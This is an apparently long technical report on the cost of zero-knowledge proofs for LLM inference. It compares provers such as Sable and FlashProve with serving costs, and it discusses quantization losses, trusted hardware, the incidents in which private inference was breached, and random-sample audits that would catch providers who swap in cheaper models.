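The greater inconvenience is for the people checking, who would have to download a new 6.5-megabyte commitment each time. Its fresh random numbers would also make it look unrelated to the old one, even if the weights were the same. For a closed model, the provider would presumably need another proof that the two match. Sable's commitment, which hides nothing, never needs replacing.

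One-time work matters more for a model that few people use. If a company fine-tuned its own version of Maverick and proved only 100 requests, committing to the weights would add 23 seconds to each, more than twice the proving time in a full batch. Every later change to the weights would require another commitment.

Starting a prover also takes time. Sable has to compile its GPU programs once for each machine and type of GPU, which takes about 24 minutes. The first proof after each restart takes 103 seconds instead of 92.5 for a 4,096-token sequence. Solberg's main results leave out both delays, which is reasonable for a prover that runs all day but less so for one that starts only when someone requests a proof.

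## How many times the cost of serving is the cost of proving?

Proving a token with Sable takes about 140 to 200 times as much GPU time as reading one from a prompt, but only 8 to 12 times as much as generating one. Both comparisons use the same prover, model and GPU.

### The provers in one unit

The next table compares the provers that run on GPUs. The last three columns are calculated from the published times, at rents of $1.64 an hour for an A100, $3.10 for an H100 and $2.50 for an RTX PRO 6000. They leave out the one-time commitment to the weights.

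| Prover | Model | Text in one proof | GPU | Milliseconds per token | GPU-hours per million tokens | Dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 270M | 1 × 576 tokens | A100 | 2,290 | 636 | 1,043 |
| zkLLM | LLaMa-2-13B | 1 × 2,048 tokens | A100 | 392 | 109 | 179 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 1 × 16,384 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 24.3 | 6.74 | 16.85 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 1 × 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 22.6 | 6.27 | 15.68 |
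| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4 × 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 15.4 | 4.29 | 10.73 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 1 × about 16,000 tokens | H100 | 18.9 | 5.24 | 16.25 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 4 × about 4,000 tokens | H100 | 13.0 | 3.61 | 11.18 |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4 × 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 11.1 | 3.08 | 7.71 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 tokens | H100 | 9.0 | 2.50 | 7.74 |

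The 77 tokens a second for Attestable on four shorter sequences comes from noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The DeepProve row uses the time Xia and colleagues measured for a 64-token prompt and a 512-token reply. Gailly and colleagues describe DeepProve as 20 to 60 times faster than the state of the art, but they are comparing it with other provers, not with serving.

Xia and colleagues warn that published costs like these are not directly comparable, because the systems differ in security level, number format and input length. The proofs also differ in what they guarantee.

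Even so, these differences are too small to explain the fall in cost since 2024. GPU-hours per million tokens fell by a factor of 44 between zkLLM and FlashProve. The dollar cost fell by a factor of only 23, because an H100 rents for nearly twice as much as an A100.

### How much of the gain comes from newer GPUs?

The newer provers also handle larger models, so proving time per token understates their progress. Solberg corrects for this by dividing proving time by the number of tokens and the number of parameters. zkLLM takes 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens and 13 billion parameters, or 30.2 picoseconds per token per parameter. Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds on Qwen2.5-32B, 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM. FlashProve takes 0.56 picoseconds per token per active parameter, 54 times less than zkLLM.

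Part of Sable's gain comes from its GPU, which has 3.5 times as many cores as the A100 and a higher clock speed. Solberg does not calculate how large that part is. If proving speed rose in proportion to the number of cores, the extra cores would account for a factor of 3.5, leaving a factor of 11 to 18. If the clock were also twice as fast, a factor of 6 to 9 would remain. The hardware probably helped less than that, because some of Sable's largest sumcheck rounds already use 83% to 88% of the card's memory bandwidth, and extra cores do not speed up such steps.

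Comparing rental costs is another way to account for better hardware, since a faster card usually costs more per hour. At the rents above, proving with Sable costs 26 to 41 times less per parameter and token than proving with zkLLM, instead of 40 to 64 times less.

Better proof systems explain only part of the remaining difference. Proving time per parameter and token tends to fall as models grow, even with the same prover and GPU. zkLLM took 289 picoseconds per parameter and token for OPT-125M, but only 27 for OPT-13B. Sable's model is two and a half times the size of zkLLM's largest, so some of Sable's advantage may come from model size. Sable also saves work by not hiding the weights, whereas zkLLM and FlashProve both hide them.

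### The published ratios and their baselines

| Prover and model | Published overhead ratio | Serving baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 41 to 50 | Sable's own serving engine, with 16 generated tokens per sequence |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | About 90 | FP8 in SGLang, one request of 4,096 tokens, 16 of them generated |
| Sable, Qwen3-32B | 50 to 68 | Sable's own serving engine, with 16 generated tokens per sequence |
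| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17 to 21 | Sable's own serving engine, with 16 generated tokens per sequence |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41 | Sable's own serving engine, prefill of 4,096 tokens only |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 70 to 95 | GPU time for prefill in vLLM, an open-source serving program |
| zkLLM | "Thousands" | Ordinary inference |

The ratios for Sable come from Solberg, and Pogorelec reports the one for FlashProve. The last row comes from *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), which cites zkLLM.

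A rough calculation supports the estimate that proving takes thousands of times as long as serving. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so running 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 53 trillion operations. An A100, rated at 312 trillion operations a second, would need 0.17 seconds at full speed, or 0.34 seconds at a more realistic half speed. zkLLM's proving time of 803 seconds is about 4,700 times the full-speed figure and 2,400 times the half-speed one.

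Training has a similar gap. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one step of fine-tuning with VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

Sable's lowest ratio, 17, is for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and it is low mostly because the server is slow. Solberg's serving engine takes 201 milliseconds to generate one token with this mixture-of-experts model, compared with 38 for the larger, dense Qwen3-32B. Serving a 4,096-token sequence takes about 5.1 seconds, including 2.06 for prefill, and proving it takes 84.7 seconds, or 17 times as long. If the engine generated tokens as quickly as it does with the dense model, serving would take about 2.6 seconds, and the same proof would take 32 times as long as serving.

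Proving with Sable costs about 140 to 200 times as much as prefill in SGLang, roughly twice FlashProve's ratio of 70 to 95. Sable's published ratio is lower than FlashProve's, at 41 to 50, because its baseline includes some slow generation in an engine that one developer wrote for the purpose, while FlashProve's is prefill alone in fast, widely used software. The models, GPUs and text lengths still differ, so this comparison does not settle which design is more efficient.

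FlashProve's ratio also depends on proving full batches. If the range of 70 to 95 is based on its usual speed of 111 tokens a second, the server it is compared with reads about 7,800 to 10,500 tokens per second of GPU time. FlashProve proves a single window at 17.4 tokens a second, which would raise the ratio to between 450 and 610.

### Why one prover has many ratios

A server uses far more GPU time on a generated token than on a prompt token, but a prover handles both in almost the same way.

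Even a few generated tokens can therefore change the ratio a lot. Sable proves 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds. SGLang reads a prompt of that length in 0.46 seconds, so proving takes 201 times as long. In Solberg's comparison, the server also generates 15 more tokens after the first, which takes about 0.6 seconds. Those tokens are less than half a percent of the text, but they more than double the serving time and cut the ratio to about 87, which Solberg rounds to 90.

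The ratio is much smaller when the reply is longer. A 3,584-token prompt and a 512-token reply also total 4,096 tokens and take about the same 92.5 seconds to prove. A server that handles one request at a time, at 25.3 tokens a second, needs about 20.6 seconds to produce the reply, so the proof takes only 4.5 times as long.

A large provider would batch its requests, so the worked example from the section on serving costs is a fairer baseline. In that test, SGLang served 32 requests together in FP8, each with a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply. The ratios below compare this baseline with Sable's proving time, which is 15.4 milliseconds per token when a proof covers four sequences and 22.6 when it covers one.

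- **Prompt tokens.** The server reads 131,072 prompt tokens in 14.6 seconds, or 0.111 milliseconds each. Proving takes 139 to 203 times as long.
- **Generated tokens.** At 542 tokens a second, each takes 1.85 milliseconds. Proving takes 8 to 12 times as long.
- **The whole job.** The server handles 147,456 tokens in 44.8 seconds, an average of 0.304 milliseconds each. Proving takes 51 to 74 times as long.

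The calculation assumes that proving takes the same time per token for these 4,608-token requests as for the 4,096-token sequences Solberg timed. The difference is at most about 3%, by the formula in the previous section. The calculation also assumes that the provider keeps its serving and proving GPUs equally busy. If the serving GPUs sat idle half the time to leave room for busy periods, while the proving GPUs worked through a queue around the clock, the ratio for the whole job would fall to between 25 and 37.

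Only one token in nine is generated, but generating those tokens takes 30 of the 44.8 seconds. The ratio for the whole job is therefore much closer to the ratio for generated tokens than you would expect from the token counts. Averaging the two lower ratios by number of tokens would give 124 instead of the correct 51.

The same speeds give an estimate for other mixes of prompt and reply:

| Tokens in the prompt and reply | Share generated | Serving time per token (milliseconds) | Overhead ratio |
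|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0% | 0.11 | 139 to 203 |
| 4,000 and 100 | 2% | 0.15 | 101 to 147 |
| 4,096 and 512 | 11% | 0.30 | 51 to 74 |
| 1,000 and 200 | 17% | 0.40 | 39 to 56 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 50% | 0.98 | 16 to 23 |
| 200 and 1,000 | 83% | 1.56 | 10 to 15 |
| Reply only | 100% | 1.85 | 8 to 12 |

Most of the fall comes early, and the ratio has halved by the time generated tokens make up about 6% of the text. A service that sorts long documents into categories would therefore have a far higher ratio than one that writes long answers to short questions, even with the same model and prover. The ratios in the lower rows are less certain and probably somewhat too low, because a server generates tokens faster when the text before them is short.

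Anything that makes serving cheaper without changing the proof raises the ratio. For example, when a server reuses the cached opening of a prompt, Sable's proof still has to cover those tokens. If the server in the example could reuse three quarters of every prompt, its prefill time would fall from 14.6 seconds to about 3.7, and the ratio for the whole job would rise from 51–74 to about 67–98. Speculative decoding also raises the ratio for generated tokens when it saves GPU time.

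A low ratio doesn't necessarily mean the prover is efficient, because inefficient serving also lowers the ratio. A server that handles one request at a time takes 39.5 milliseconds to generate a token, longer than Sable takes to prove one, so the ratio for generated tokens is only 0.4 to 0.6.

### Comparing the same model

Sable proves an integer version of the model, which is slower to serve and slightly less accurate than the FP8 version. Solberg's engine takes about 77 seconds for the batched job, compared with 44.8 for the FP8 server. Measured against Solberg's engine, the overhead ratio is 30 to 43 instead of 51 to 74.

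Both ratios are correct, but they apply to different providers. The lower one is the added cost of a proof for a provider that already serves the integer model. A provider that now serves FP8 would have to pay for both the proof and the slower server. If its current cost is 1, serving the integer model costs 1.7 and the proof costs another 51 to 74, for a total of about 53 to 76.

The customer would also get a slightly weaker model, a loss the overhead ratio doesn't include. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Solberg measured 83.2% for the original Qwen2.5-32B, 83.0% for the FP8 version and 81.8% for the integer version. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the scores were 88.6%, 88.4% and 88.0%.

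Solberg estimates that reducing the loss by using 12-bit queries and keys would multiply the proving time by 1.30 at 4,096 tokens and by 1.68 at 16,384. At 4,096 tokens, the ratio for the batched job would rise to about 66–97.

Sable's ratio also leaves out the work of shrinking its proof, which is 135 megabytes for one 4,096-token sequence. The usual method is recursion, in which the prover makes a second, smaller proof that the first one is valid. Solberg has built the part that proves the verifier's hashing and estimates that it would add about 5.5 seconds, or 6%, to the 92.5 seconds. That estimate excludes the rest of the verifier's arithmetic and the steps that would add secrecy. If those add similarly little time, shrinking the proof would change the ratio much less than the mix of prompt and reply does.

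### When the prover and the server use different GPUs

A ratio of GPU-hours can mislead when the GPUs have different hourly prices. FlashProve takes 2.50 GPU-hours on an H100 for proving, 81 times the 0.031 that NVIDIA's highest-throughput configuration takes to serve the same Maverick model on B200s. Because a B200 costs more than twice as much per hour as an H100, the ratio in dollars is 36 ($7.74 against $0.21).

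On a server set up for speed, with eight B200s serving a single user, serving would cost about $15 per million tokens, twice as much as proving with FlashProve. If several users shared the server, the ratio of proving cost to serving cost would go back up.

These ratios are based on every token FlashProve reads, although the default proof checks only one token in each window. Checking every reply token under the default policy takes 9.2 seconds of GPU time per token. If NVIDIA's throughput figure counts generated tokens, the server needs about a ninth of a millisecond for each, so the ratio would be around 83,000. The optional policy for whole replies avoids nearly all of this extra work.

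### The provider's hardware and the customer's bill

Customers do not see how many GPU-hours their requests use, so they would naturally compare the cost of a proof with the price on their bill. Willison (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, at $0.20 per million prompt tokens and $1.20 per million generated tokens. At those prices, a request with 4,096 prompt tokens and 512 generated tokens costs 0.143 cents. The same request would cost 0.041 cents on GPT-5 nano, which is priced at $0.05 and $0.40.

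OpenAI does not publish the size of either model, and nobody has reported a proof for either. The comparison below therefore sets the cost of a Sable proof of Qwen2.5-32B against typical prices, and does not estimate the cost of proving Luna's replies. The proof costs 4.9 cents as one of a batch of four and 7.2 cents alone.

| What the proof's cost is compared with | Cost of the request without a proof (cents) | Proof cost divided by that cost |
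|---|---|---|
| GPU time for Qwen2.5-32B in FP8, 32 requests at once | 0.097 | 51 to 74 |
| List price of GPT-5 nano | 0.041 | 121 to 176 |
| List price of GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.143 | 34 to 50 |
| Average market price of $0.65 per million tokens | 0.300 | 16 to 24 |

The GPU comparison is the right one for a provider deciding how much hardware to add. At a ratio of 51, each serving GPU would need 51 more for proofs, if all were equally busy. Raising the provider's list prices would make proofs look cheaper relative to revenue but would not reduce the number of GPUs needed.

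A customer can use list prices to work out how much larger the bill would be only if the provider sells proofs at cost. At Luna's prices, a customer who bought the proof at cost would pay 35 to 51 times as much in total as for the text alone. A provider that wanted the same percentage profit on proofs as on text would charge more, and the bill would then grow by the provider's own ratio of proving cost to serving cost, whatever its list prices.

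List prices also differ less than GPU costs between prompts and replies. OpenAI charges six times as much for a token Luna generates as for a prompt token, while in the batched Qwen example a generated token takes 17 times as much GPU time. A Sable proof costs 54 to 78 times Luna's price per prompt token and 9 to 13 times its price per generated token. For a customer who sends long documents and asks for short answers, the proof would therefore cost a smaller multiple of the bill than of the provider's GPU cost for serving.

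The multiple hardly matters to someone who wants a single proof. A customer might gladly pay seven cents to check one important answer that cost a seventh of a cent to serve.

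## Could a provider prove every answer?

At an overhead ratio of 50, a service that runs on 1,000 GPUs would need another 50,000 to prove every answer, if all the GPUs are the same type and equally busy. The table below gives the cost at three ratios, assuming the November rent of $3.10 an hour for an H100. The 1,000 serving GPUs alone would cost about $27 million a year.

| Overhead ratio | Example | Extra GPUs | Extra rent per year | Fall needed for a 10% surcharge |
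|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Sable, short prompts and long replies | 10,000 | $272 million | 100-fold |
| 50 | Sable, long prompts and shorter replies | 50,000 | $1.36 billion | 500-fold |
| 90 | FlashProve, compared with a busy server | 90,000 | $2.44 billion | 900-fold |

The ratio in the last row is close to the 94 that Pogorelec gives for the heaviest load Anthropic tested. Across all of Anthropic's runs, the ratio was about 72. The higher figure is safer for planning because a large provider probably keeps its servers busy.

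A provider could prove only a small share of its answers by using its serving GPUs when they are idle. If proving an answer took 50 times as much GPU time as serving it, and the 1,000 GPUs spent half their time serving customers and the other half making proofs, they could prove 2% of the answers.

### How far the ratio would have to fall

Proofs would add 10% to the cost of serving if the ratio fell to 0.1, or six minutes of proving for each hour of serving. GPU-hours per million proved tokens fell by a factor of 44 in the 31 months between zkLLM and FlashProve. At that pace, a further 500-fold fall would take a little over four years. The ratio would probably fall more slowly, because serving is getting cheaper too and better GPUs speed up both proving and serving.

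Better engineering of today's provers would close only a small part of the gap between proving and serving. Solberg estimates that Sable would run 1.6 to 2.5 times faster than measured if the GPU never had to wait. Closing the rest of the gap requires doing less work per token, or hardware that speeds up proving more than serving.

A prover like Sable also has a minimum overhead, because it has to run the model over the finished text at least once to get the values it proves. In the batched Qwen example, the prompts and replies contain 147,456 tokens. Reading them at the server's prefill speed takes about 16.4 seconds, which is 37% of the 44.8 seconds the server needed for the whole job. Proving would therefore add 37% to the serving time even if the rest of the proof took no time. With a 200-token prompt and a 1,000-token reply, the minimum is only about 7%, because generating tokens is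 much slower than reading them.

A server could avoid the second run by saving its intermediate values as it generates the reply, but for long texts these take up terabytes. For services that mostly process long prompts, no method seems able to prove the whole computation for every answer at a 10% surcharge.

### Waiting for the proof

The provider can send the reply at once and the proof when it is ready, so someone who only wants to read the reply doesn't have to wait for the proof. The delay matters more for an agent, a program in which a model takes many steps and each depends on the last. An agent that made 20 calls in a row and waited for a full FlashProve batch each time would spend 74 minutes waiting. It could act before each proof arrived, but then it would find out about a failed proof too late to prevent the action.

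More GPUs can shorten the wait for a proof without reducing its cost. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop account on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. For smaller models, proving is already fast enough to keep up with serving one user. Sable proves 44 tokens a second on one GPU, and the same GPU generates about 25 tokens a second for a single user. But a provider's server handles many users at once, so it generates more tokens a second than this comparison counts.

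A provider also can't save money by delaying the proofs. If it needed 50,000 proving GPUs to keep up but had only 1,000, each day of traffic would create 50 days of proving work.

### Storing and checking the proofs

A FlashProve proof for 1,024 tokens takes up 18.78 MB, while the text itself is only about 4 kB. At the speed Razzaq lists, the 90,000 H100s in the table would prove about 9,800 such requests a second, producing 184 GB of proofs a second, or about 16 petabytes a day. The provider could store the proofs and send them only to customers who ask, which would save bandwidth, but proving would take just as much computation.

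A fleet of this size would also use up FlashProve's hiding commitment in about 28 minutes, so customers would have to keep track of about 50 new commitments a day.

Sable's proofs are larger still, at 106 to 477 MiB depending on the model and the length of the text. Solberg considers it impractical to return one with every response.

Checking a proof takes much less computation than producing it, but the work is still substantial compared with serving the request. In the batched Qwen example, the server spends 1.4 seconds of GPU time on each request, while checking a Sable proof of similar length takes 18.8 seconds on one processor core. A core is much cheaper than a GPU, and the verifier doesn't need the weights. But if customers checked all 9,800 FlashProve proofs a second, at 21 seconds each, they would need about 205,000 cores.

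This burden should shrink with better software. The part of Sable's verifier that Solberg has compiled into machine code takes only 1.3 of the 18.8 seconds, and most of the rest is spent running slow Python. Solberg expects a fully compiled verifier to take a few seconds.

The provers also need a lot of ordinary memory. Pogorelec gives about 290 GB per GPU for FlashProve and Solberg about 260 GB, compared with at most 188 GB for Sable. Anthropic's tests also used 24 processor cores for one GPU. At these rates, 90,000 GPUs would need 2.2 million cores and up to 26 petabytes of memory, although GPUs in the same machine could perhaps share one copy of the weights.

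FlashProve stops at 1,024 tokens and Sable ran out of memory at 32,000, so a service that accepts longer conversations could not prove every answer with either system.

### What the integer model costs customers

A provider that uses Sable has to serve the integer model, which predicts text less well than the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg measured a perplexity 8.3% above that of the 16-bit version. Two ordinary 8-bit versions were only 0.7% and 1.6% above it, so most of the loss comes from what the proof requires, not from using fewer bits. On the MMLU exam, the integer model lost 1.4 points, while the ordinary 8-bit versions lost at most 0.2.

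Perplexity can understate the loss in accuracy. The integer version of Qwen3-30B-A3B has a perplexity only 1.9% above the original's, but it lost 1.6 points on MMLU and 1.4 on the GSM8K math problems. Solberg found that, on exam questions, the gap between the scores of the best and second-best choices is smaller for the Qwen3 models than for Qwen2.5-32B. Rounding errors of about the same size therefore change more of the Qwen3 models' answers.

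Conversion to integers can also change how a model writes. Under the GSM8K prompt, the original Qwen3-32B began 92 of its 1,319 answers in a chatty, step-by-step style, while the integer version began 527 that way. Answers in this style were wrong more often, which accounts for most of the 1.7 points the model lost on the test. A customer might well notice the new style before the lower accuracy.

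For a single request, the integer model generates slightly more tokens a second than FP8 (27.5 against 25.3), but in batches of 32 it decodes at only 79% of the FP8 rate, and the whole job takes 1.7 times as long. The service with 1,000 GPUs would need about 1,700 to handle the same traffic, even without proving anything. The extra 700 are few compared with the 50,000 GPUs used for proving, but they are seven times what a 10% surcharge allows. With today's serving software, Sable would miss that target even if proving needed no GPUs.

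A provider that promises a proof for every answer also needs the integer model to work on every input. Solberg looked for inputs that push a value outside its permitted range and found none in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause such failures. The test covered prompts but not generated replies, and someone who knows the weights could still search for an input that fails.

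### Serving one version and proving another

To avoid these losses, a provider might keep serving its floating-point model and use the integer version only for proofs. Many honest replies would then have no valid proof. If disagreements were independent, the 86.3% agreement between the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B would mean that a five-token reply matched throughout only 48% of the time. Solberg measured this agreement on encyclopedia text. It may be higher on the model's own replies, where the model probably gives its top choices higher probability, but a long reply still has many tokens at which the two versions could diverge.

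The provider would then have to choose between bad options. It could use a looser test, as FlashProve's optional policy does, and accept that a cheaper model might pass too. It could send the integer model's reply instead, but the customer may already have acted on the first one. Or it could report that the proof failed, but customers could not tell whether the cause was rounding or a swapped model. If rounding made 5% of an honest provider's proofs fail, a dishonest one could cheat on a few percent of requests and blame the rounding.

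Song therefore aims for proofs to fail on at most one in 2^20 honest replies, or about one in a million. The FlashProve fleet would handle 840 million requests a day, so at that rate about 800 honest replies a day would still lack a proof. FlashProve-Next tries to reach this rate with partial checks of the floating-point computation.

### Where a full proof may be worth its price

These costs matter much less when there are few answers to prove. For example, someone could prove every answer Qwen2.5-32B gives to the 14,042 questions in MMLU. The prompts average about 700 tokens, or 9.8 million in total. Sable would need about 42 GPU-hours, or $105, to prove the answers in full batches. Proving each answer separately would take about 46 seconds per answer, by the formula fitted to Solberg's timings, and cost about $450 in total. Proving the answers in a safety evaluation of the same size would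 cost about as much, which is probably little compared with the cost of designing the evaluation.

Anthropic proposes evaluation as one use for these proofs, but proving the evaluation answers establishes only which model the evaluator tested. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that recognizes test prompts and sends only those to the advertised model. To rule this out, the provider would also have to prove some replies to ordinary customers under the same commitment.

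Similarly, a company that suspects a routing service is giving it a cheaper model than it paid for could buy a few proofs for several cents each, as long as the service lets it pick which requests to prove.

Full proofs also suit decisions that someone may have to account for later, such as a medical recommendation or a refused loan. Anyone can check the proof years later without the weights or the original hardware. A 4,096-token Sable proof costs about six cents and takes up 141 MB, so keeping one for every such decision is affordable. However, the person checking a Sable proof has to see the whole prompt, which in these cases may contain private records.

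Compliance with agreements is harder to prove. Anthropic suggests that regulators could use proofs to confirm that a provider's chips serve approved models. Constantin connects this with the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pace the development of frontier AI. But Song points out that a FlashProve-Next proof shows that the provider holds a valid computation, but not which GPU performed it. The same is true of FlashProve and Sable, so a regulator could not tell from valid proofs whether other chips in the building were training a new model.

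To find that out from proofs alone, the regulator would have to account for nearly all the chips' time, which is close to proving everything. At a ratio of 50, about 98% of the provider's GPUs would be making proofs. Proofs are far more practical for a narrower rule, such as one requiring an approved model to produce every answer in one sensitive application.

### Trusted hardware for every answer

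A provider can use trusted hardware to cover every answer for a few percent of the cost of serving. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a section of the machine whose memory the hardware encrypts so that the operator cannot read or change it. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This signed fingerprint is called an attestation. Before sending a prompt, the customer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code the provider has published. That code must itself check that it has loaded the right weights.

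*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with confidential computing on and off, on a server with eight B200 GPUs. For a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, the protection reduced throughput by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. A service with 1,000 GPUs would need 15 to 31 more to make up for such a loss, compared with tens of thousands for full proofs.

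Almost all of the slowdown comes from communication, because arithmetic inside the GPU runs at normal speed. Each command the main processor sends to the GPU takes 15.7 microseconds with protection on and 3.45 with it off. In a simplified decoding step with 181 commands, this and other delays raised the time from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software recorded all the commands once and sent them as a unit, the protected step took only 4% longer than the unprotected one.

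A provider that installs standard serving software without such changes can lose 30% to 40% of its throughput. Even with a 40% loss, the service above would need only about 670 more GPUs.

Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, but research on older GPUs points to the same cause. *EnclaveX* (2026) finds that the penalty on an H200 is high for small batches and short prompts, and falls as both grow and the GPU spends more of its time computing. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study that traced much of the overhead to data transfers between the processor and the GPU.

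### What trusted hardware asks customers to trust

Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of the protection but did not test whether it works. According to Song, a customer has to trust the chip maker's master keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as timing or power use. The provider, which the customer wants to check, also has the best opportunity to attack the hardware because the machine is in its own building. The method works only on chips that support this protection, which according to Song excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

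Failures in November 2026 came from the software around the chips. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes a test in which security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. Phala, one of the providers involved in the resulting scandal, sells only inference on trusted hardware, but its breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

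In the same month, an attacker ran malicious code inside the protected environment of another provider, NEAR AI. NEAR had left an administrative function of its serving software without a password, and a second bug made it reachable from outside. The hardware worked as intended. An attestation identifies the code the machine loaded, but it can't show that the code is free of vulnerabilities.

Because the code is public, outsiders can look for such holes, but they can also miss them. A company that reviewed NEAR's software noted the missing password in August but didn't find the two steps the attacker later used. Four volunteer reviews of a third provider, Venice, since March, including one by Miller, missed a flaw that would let an insider read customers' encrypted answers. Miller knows of only one professional audit of any of this software, from 2025.

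A proof would have caught only some of these problems. If the attacker at NEAR had altered a reply, a proof tied to the committed weights would have failed, whatever software was running. But a proof doesn't stop anyone from reading the prompts, and the provider has to read them to make the proof. Customers who want to hide their prompts from the provider need trusted hardware or something like it, even if proofs come to take little compute.

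## Is it enough to prove a random sample?

A service that needs 50,000 extra GPUs to prove every answer needs only 50 to prove one answer in 1,000. The provider can prove randomly chosen requests in full, or it can prove randomly chosen parts of the computation for a single request. Proving whole requests gives every false answer the same chance of being caught, while proving parts is much better at catching large shortcuts than small changes.

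### What an audit rate buys

The audit rate, *p*, is the share of requests chosen at random for proof. If proving a request costs *r* times as much as serving it, proving the sample adds a fraction *p* × *r* to the cost of serving all requests. With an audit rate of 0.1% and a ratio of 50, the added cost is 0.001 × 50 = 0.05, or 5%.

At an audit rate of *p*, each dishonest answer has a probability of 1 − *p* of not being sampled. If the provider gives *n* dishonest answers, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At an audit rate of 0.1%, that chance is one in 1,000 for a single dishonest answer and 1 − 0.999^3,000, or 95%, for 3,000 of them.

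| Audit rate | Added cost at a ratio of 10 | Added cost at a ratio of 50 | Added cost at a ratio of 90 | Dishonest answers that give a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 9% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 29,956 |

Routine cheating is therefore easy to catch. Suppose a service answers a million requests a day and uses a cheaper model for 1% of them. At an audit rate of 0.1%, it has about a one in 22,000 chance of going a day uncaught.

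An auditor who only wants to detect cheating on about 1% of answers doesn't need to prove them all. If 1% are dishonest, proving 299 answers chosen at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one dishonest answer, however many requests the service handles. A Sable proof costs 7.2 cents for a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply, so 299 of them would cost about $22.

Small customers get less protection. If the provider cheats only one customer, on all 500 of their requests, a service-wide audit rate of 0.1% gives just a 39% chance of catching the cheating. Customers who want better odds need a higher audit rate for their own requests.

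Sampling also doesn't reduce costs that apply to every request. Any request might be sampled, so a provider that uses Sable has to serve all of them with the integer model. For the service with 1,000 GPUs, the integer model still requires about 700 more GPUs, compared with about 50 for the proofs.

### When a penalty makes cheating unprofitable

A low chance of getting caught can still deter a provider if the penalty is large enough. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, give the condition for deterring a provider that cares only about its average profit. The audit rate *p*, times the chance that an audit exposes the cheating, times the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating once. A full proof exposes a false answer with near certainty, so the condition becomes *p* × penalty > gain. At an audit rate of 0.1%, the penalty must be more than 1,000 times the gain.

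This is a small sum for a provider that cheats to save computing costs. In the batched Qwen example, a request costs about 0.097 cents in GPU time, so even a provider that made up its answers for free would save at most that much. A penalty of one dollar for each failed audit would make such cheating unprofitable.

Random audits are a good defense against cost-cutting but a poor one against tampering with a particular reply, because the penalty needed to deter a provider with something else to gain may be impossible to collect. If someone offers the provider $10,000 for one altered answer, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million.

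If the penalty is a fixed deposit that the provider forfeits only once, however many audits it fails, the provider can keep cheating until the first failed proof comes back. A service that handles a million requests an hour and delivers proofs an hour late could save up to $970 by cheating in that hour, so a deposit of a few dollars would not deter it.

Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, use this kind of incentive in a protocol for decentralized networks, where strangers run computations for one another. Their version for AI inference is called spML. They report that the protocol has a unique Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, in which rational participants act honestly. In a Nash equilibrium, no participant can gain by changing its behavior while the others keep theirs the same. A pure strategy is a definite choice rather than a random mix of choices.

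Such schemes check the sampled work by running it again. According to Song, these schemes need verifiers who hold the model and have put up a deposit, and spML needs fixed-point arithmetic so that repeated runs match exactly. If a second run takes about as much compute as the first, a 5% budget covers one request in 20 instead of one in 1,000.

The check that takes less computation requires more trust. A company with a closed model would have to give its weights to the verifiers. A Nash equilibrium also means only that no participant can gain by deviating alone, so the provider and the verifiers might still gain by cheating together.

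### Who draws the sample, and when

As with FlashProve's one-token proofs, the provider must not be able to predict what it will have to prove. If it can still change its answers after the draw, it can replace the false ones before proving them. The provider must therefore fix all its answers before anyone draws the sample. Lim and Yong specify such an order for sampling parts of one request, and it also works for whole requests:

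1. The provider publishes a commitment to a log of all its prompts and replies for a period, such as an hour. Customers can check that the log contains the reply they received.
2. An auditor supplies a fresh random number. Alternatively, the parties use a public source of random numbers and agree beforehand which of its future values will count.
3. The number determines which requests the provider must prove, and the provider has to deliver the proofs by a deadline.

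The auditor must accept only one log for each period. If the provider could register several, it could wait for the draw and then present the log with the most favorable sample. Retries must not trigger a new draw either.

Provers such as Sable derive their challenges by hashing what they have written so far, but a provider cannot safely draw a small sample that way. A cheating prover is so unlikely to get a challenge it can pass in a full proof that retrying is hopeless, whereas a small sample can easily miss false answers. If 1,000 answers in the log are false and the audit rate is 0.1%, the draw misses all of them 37% of the time. The provider could keep changing an irrelevant detail in the log and hashing it again, and expect to escape after about three attempts.

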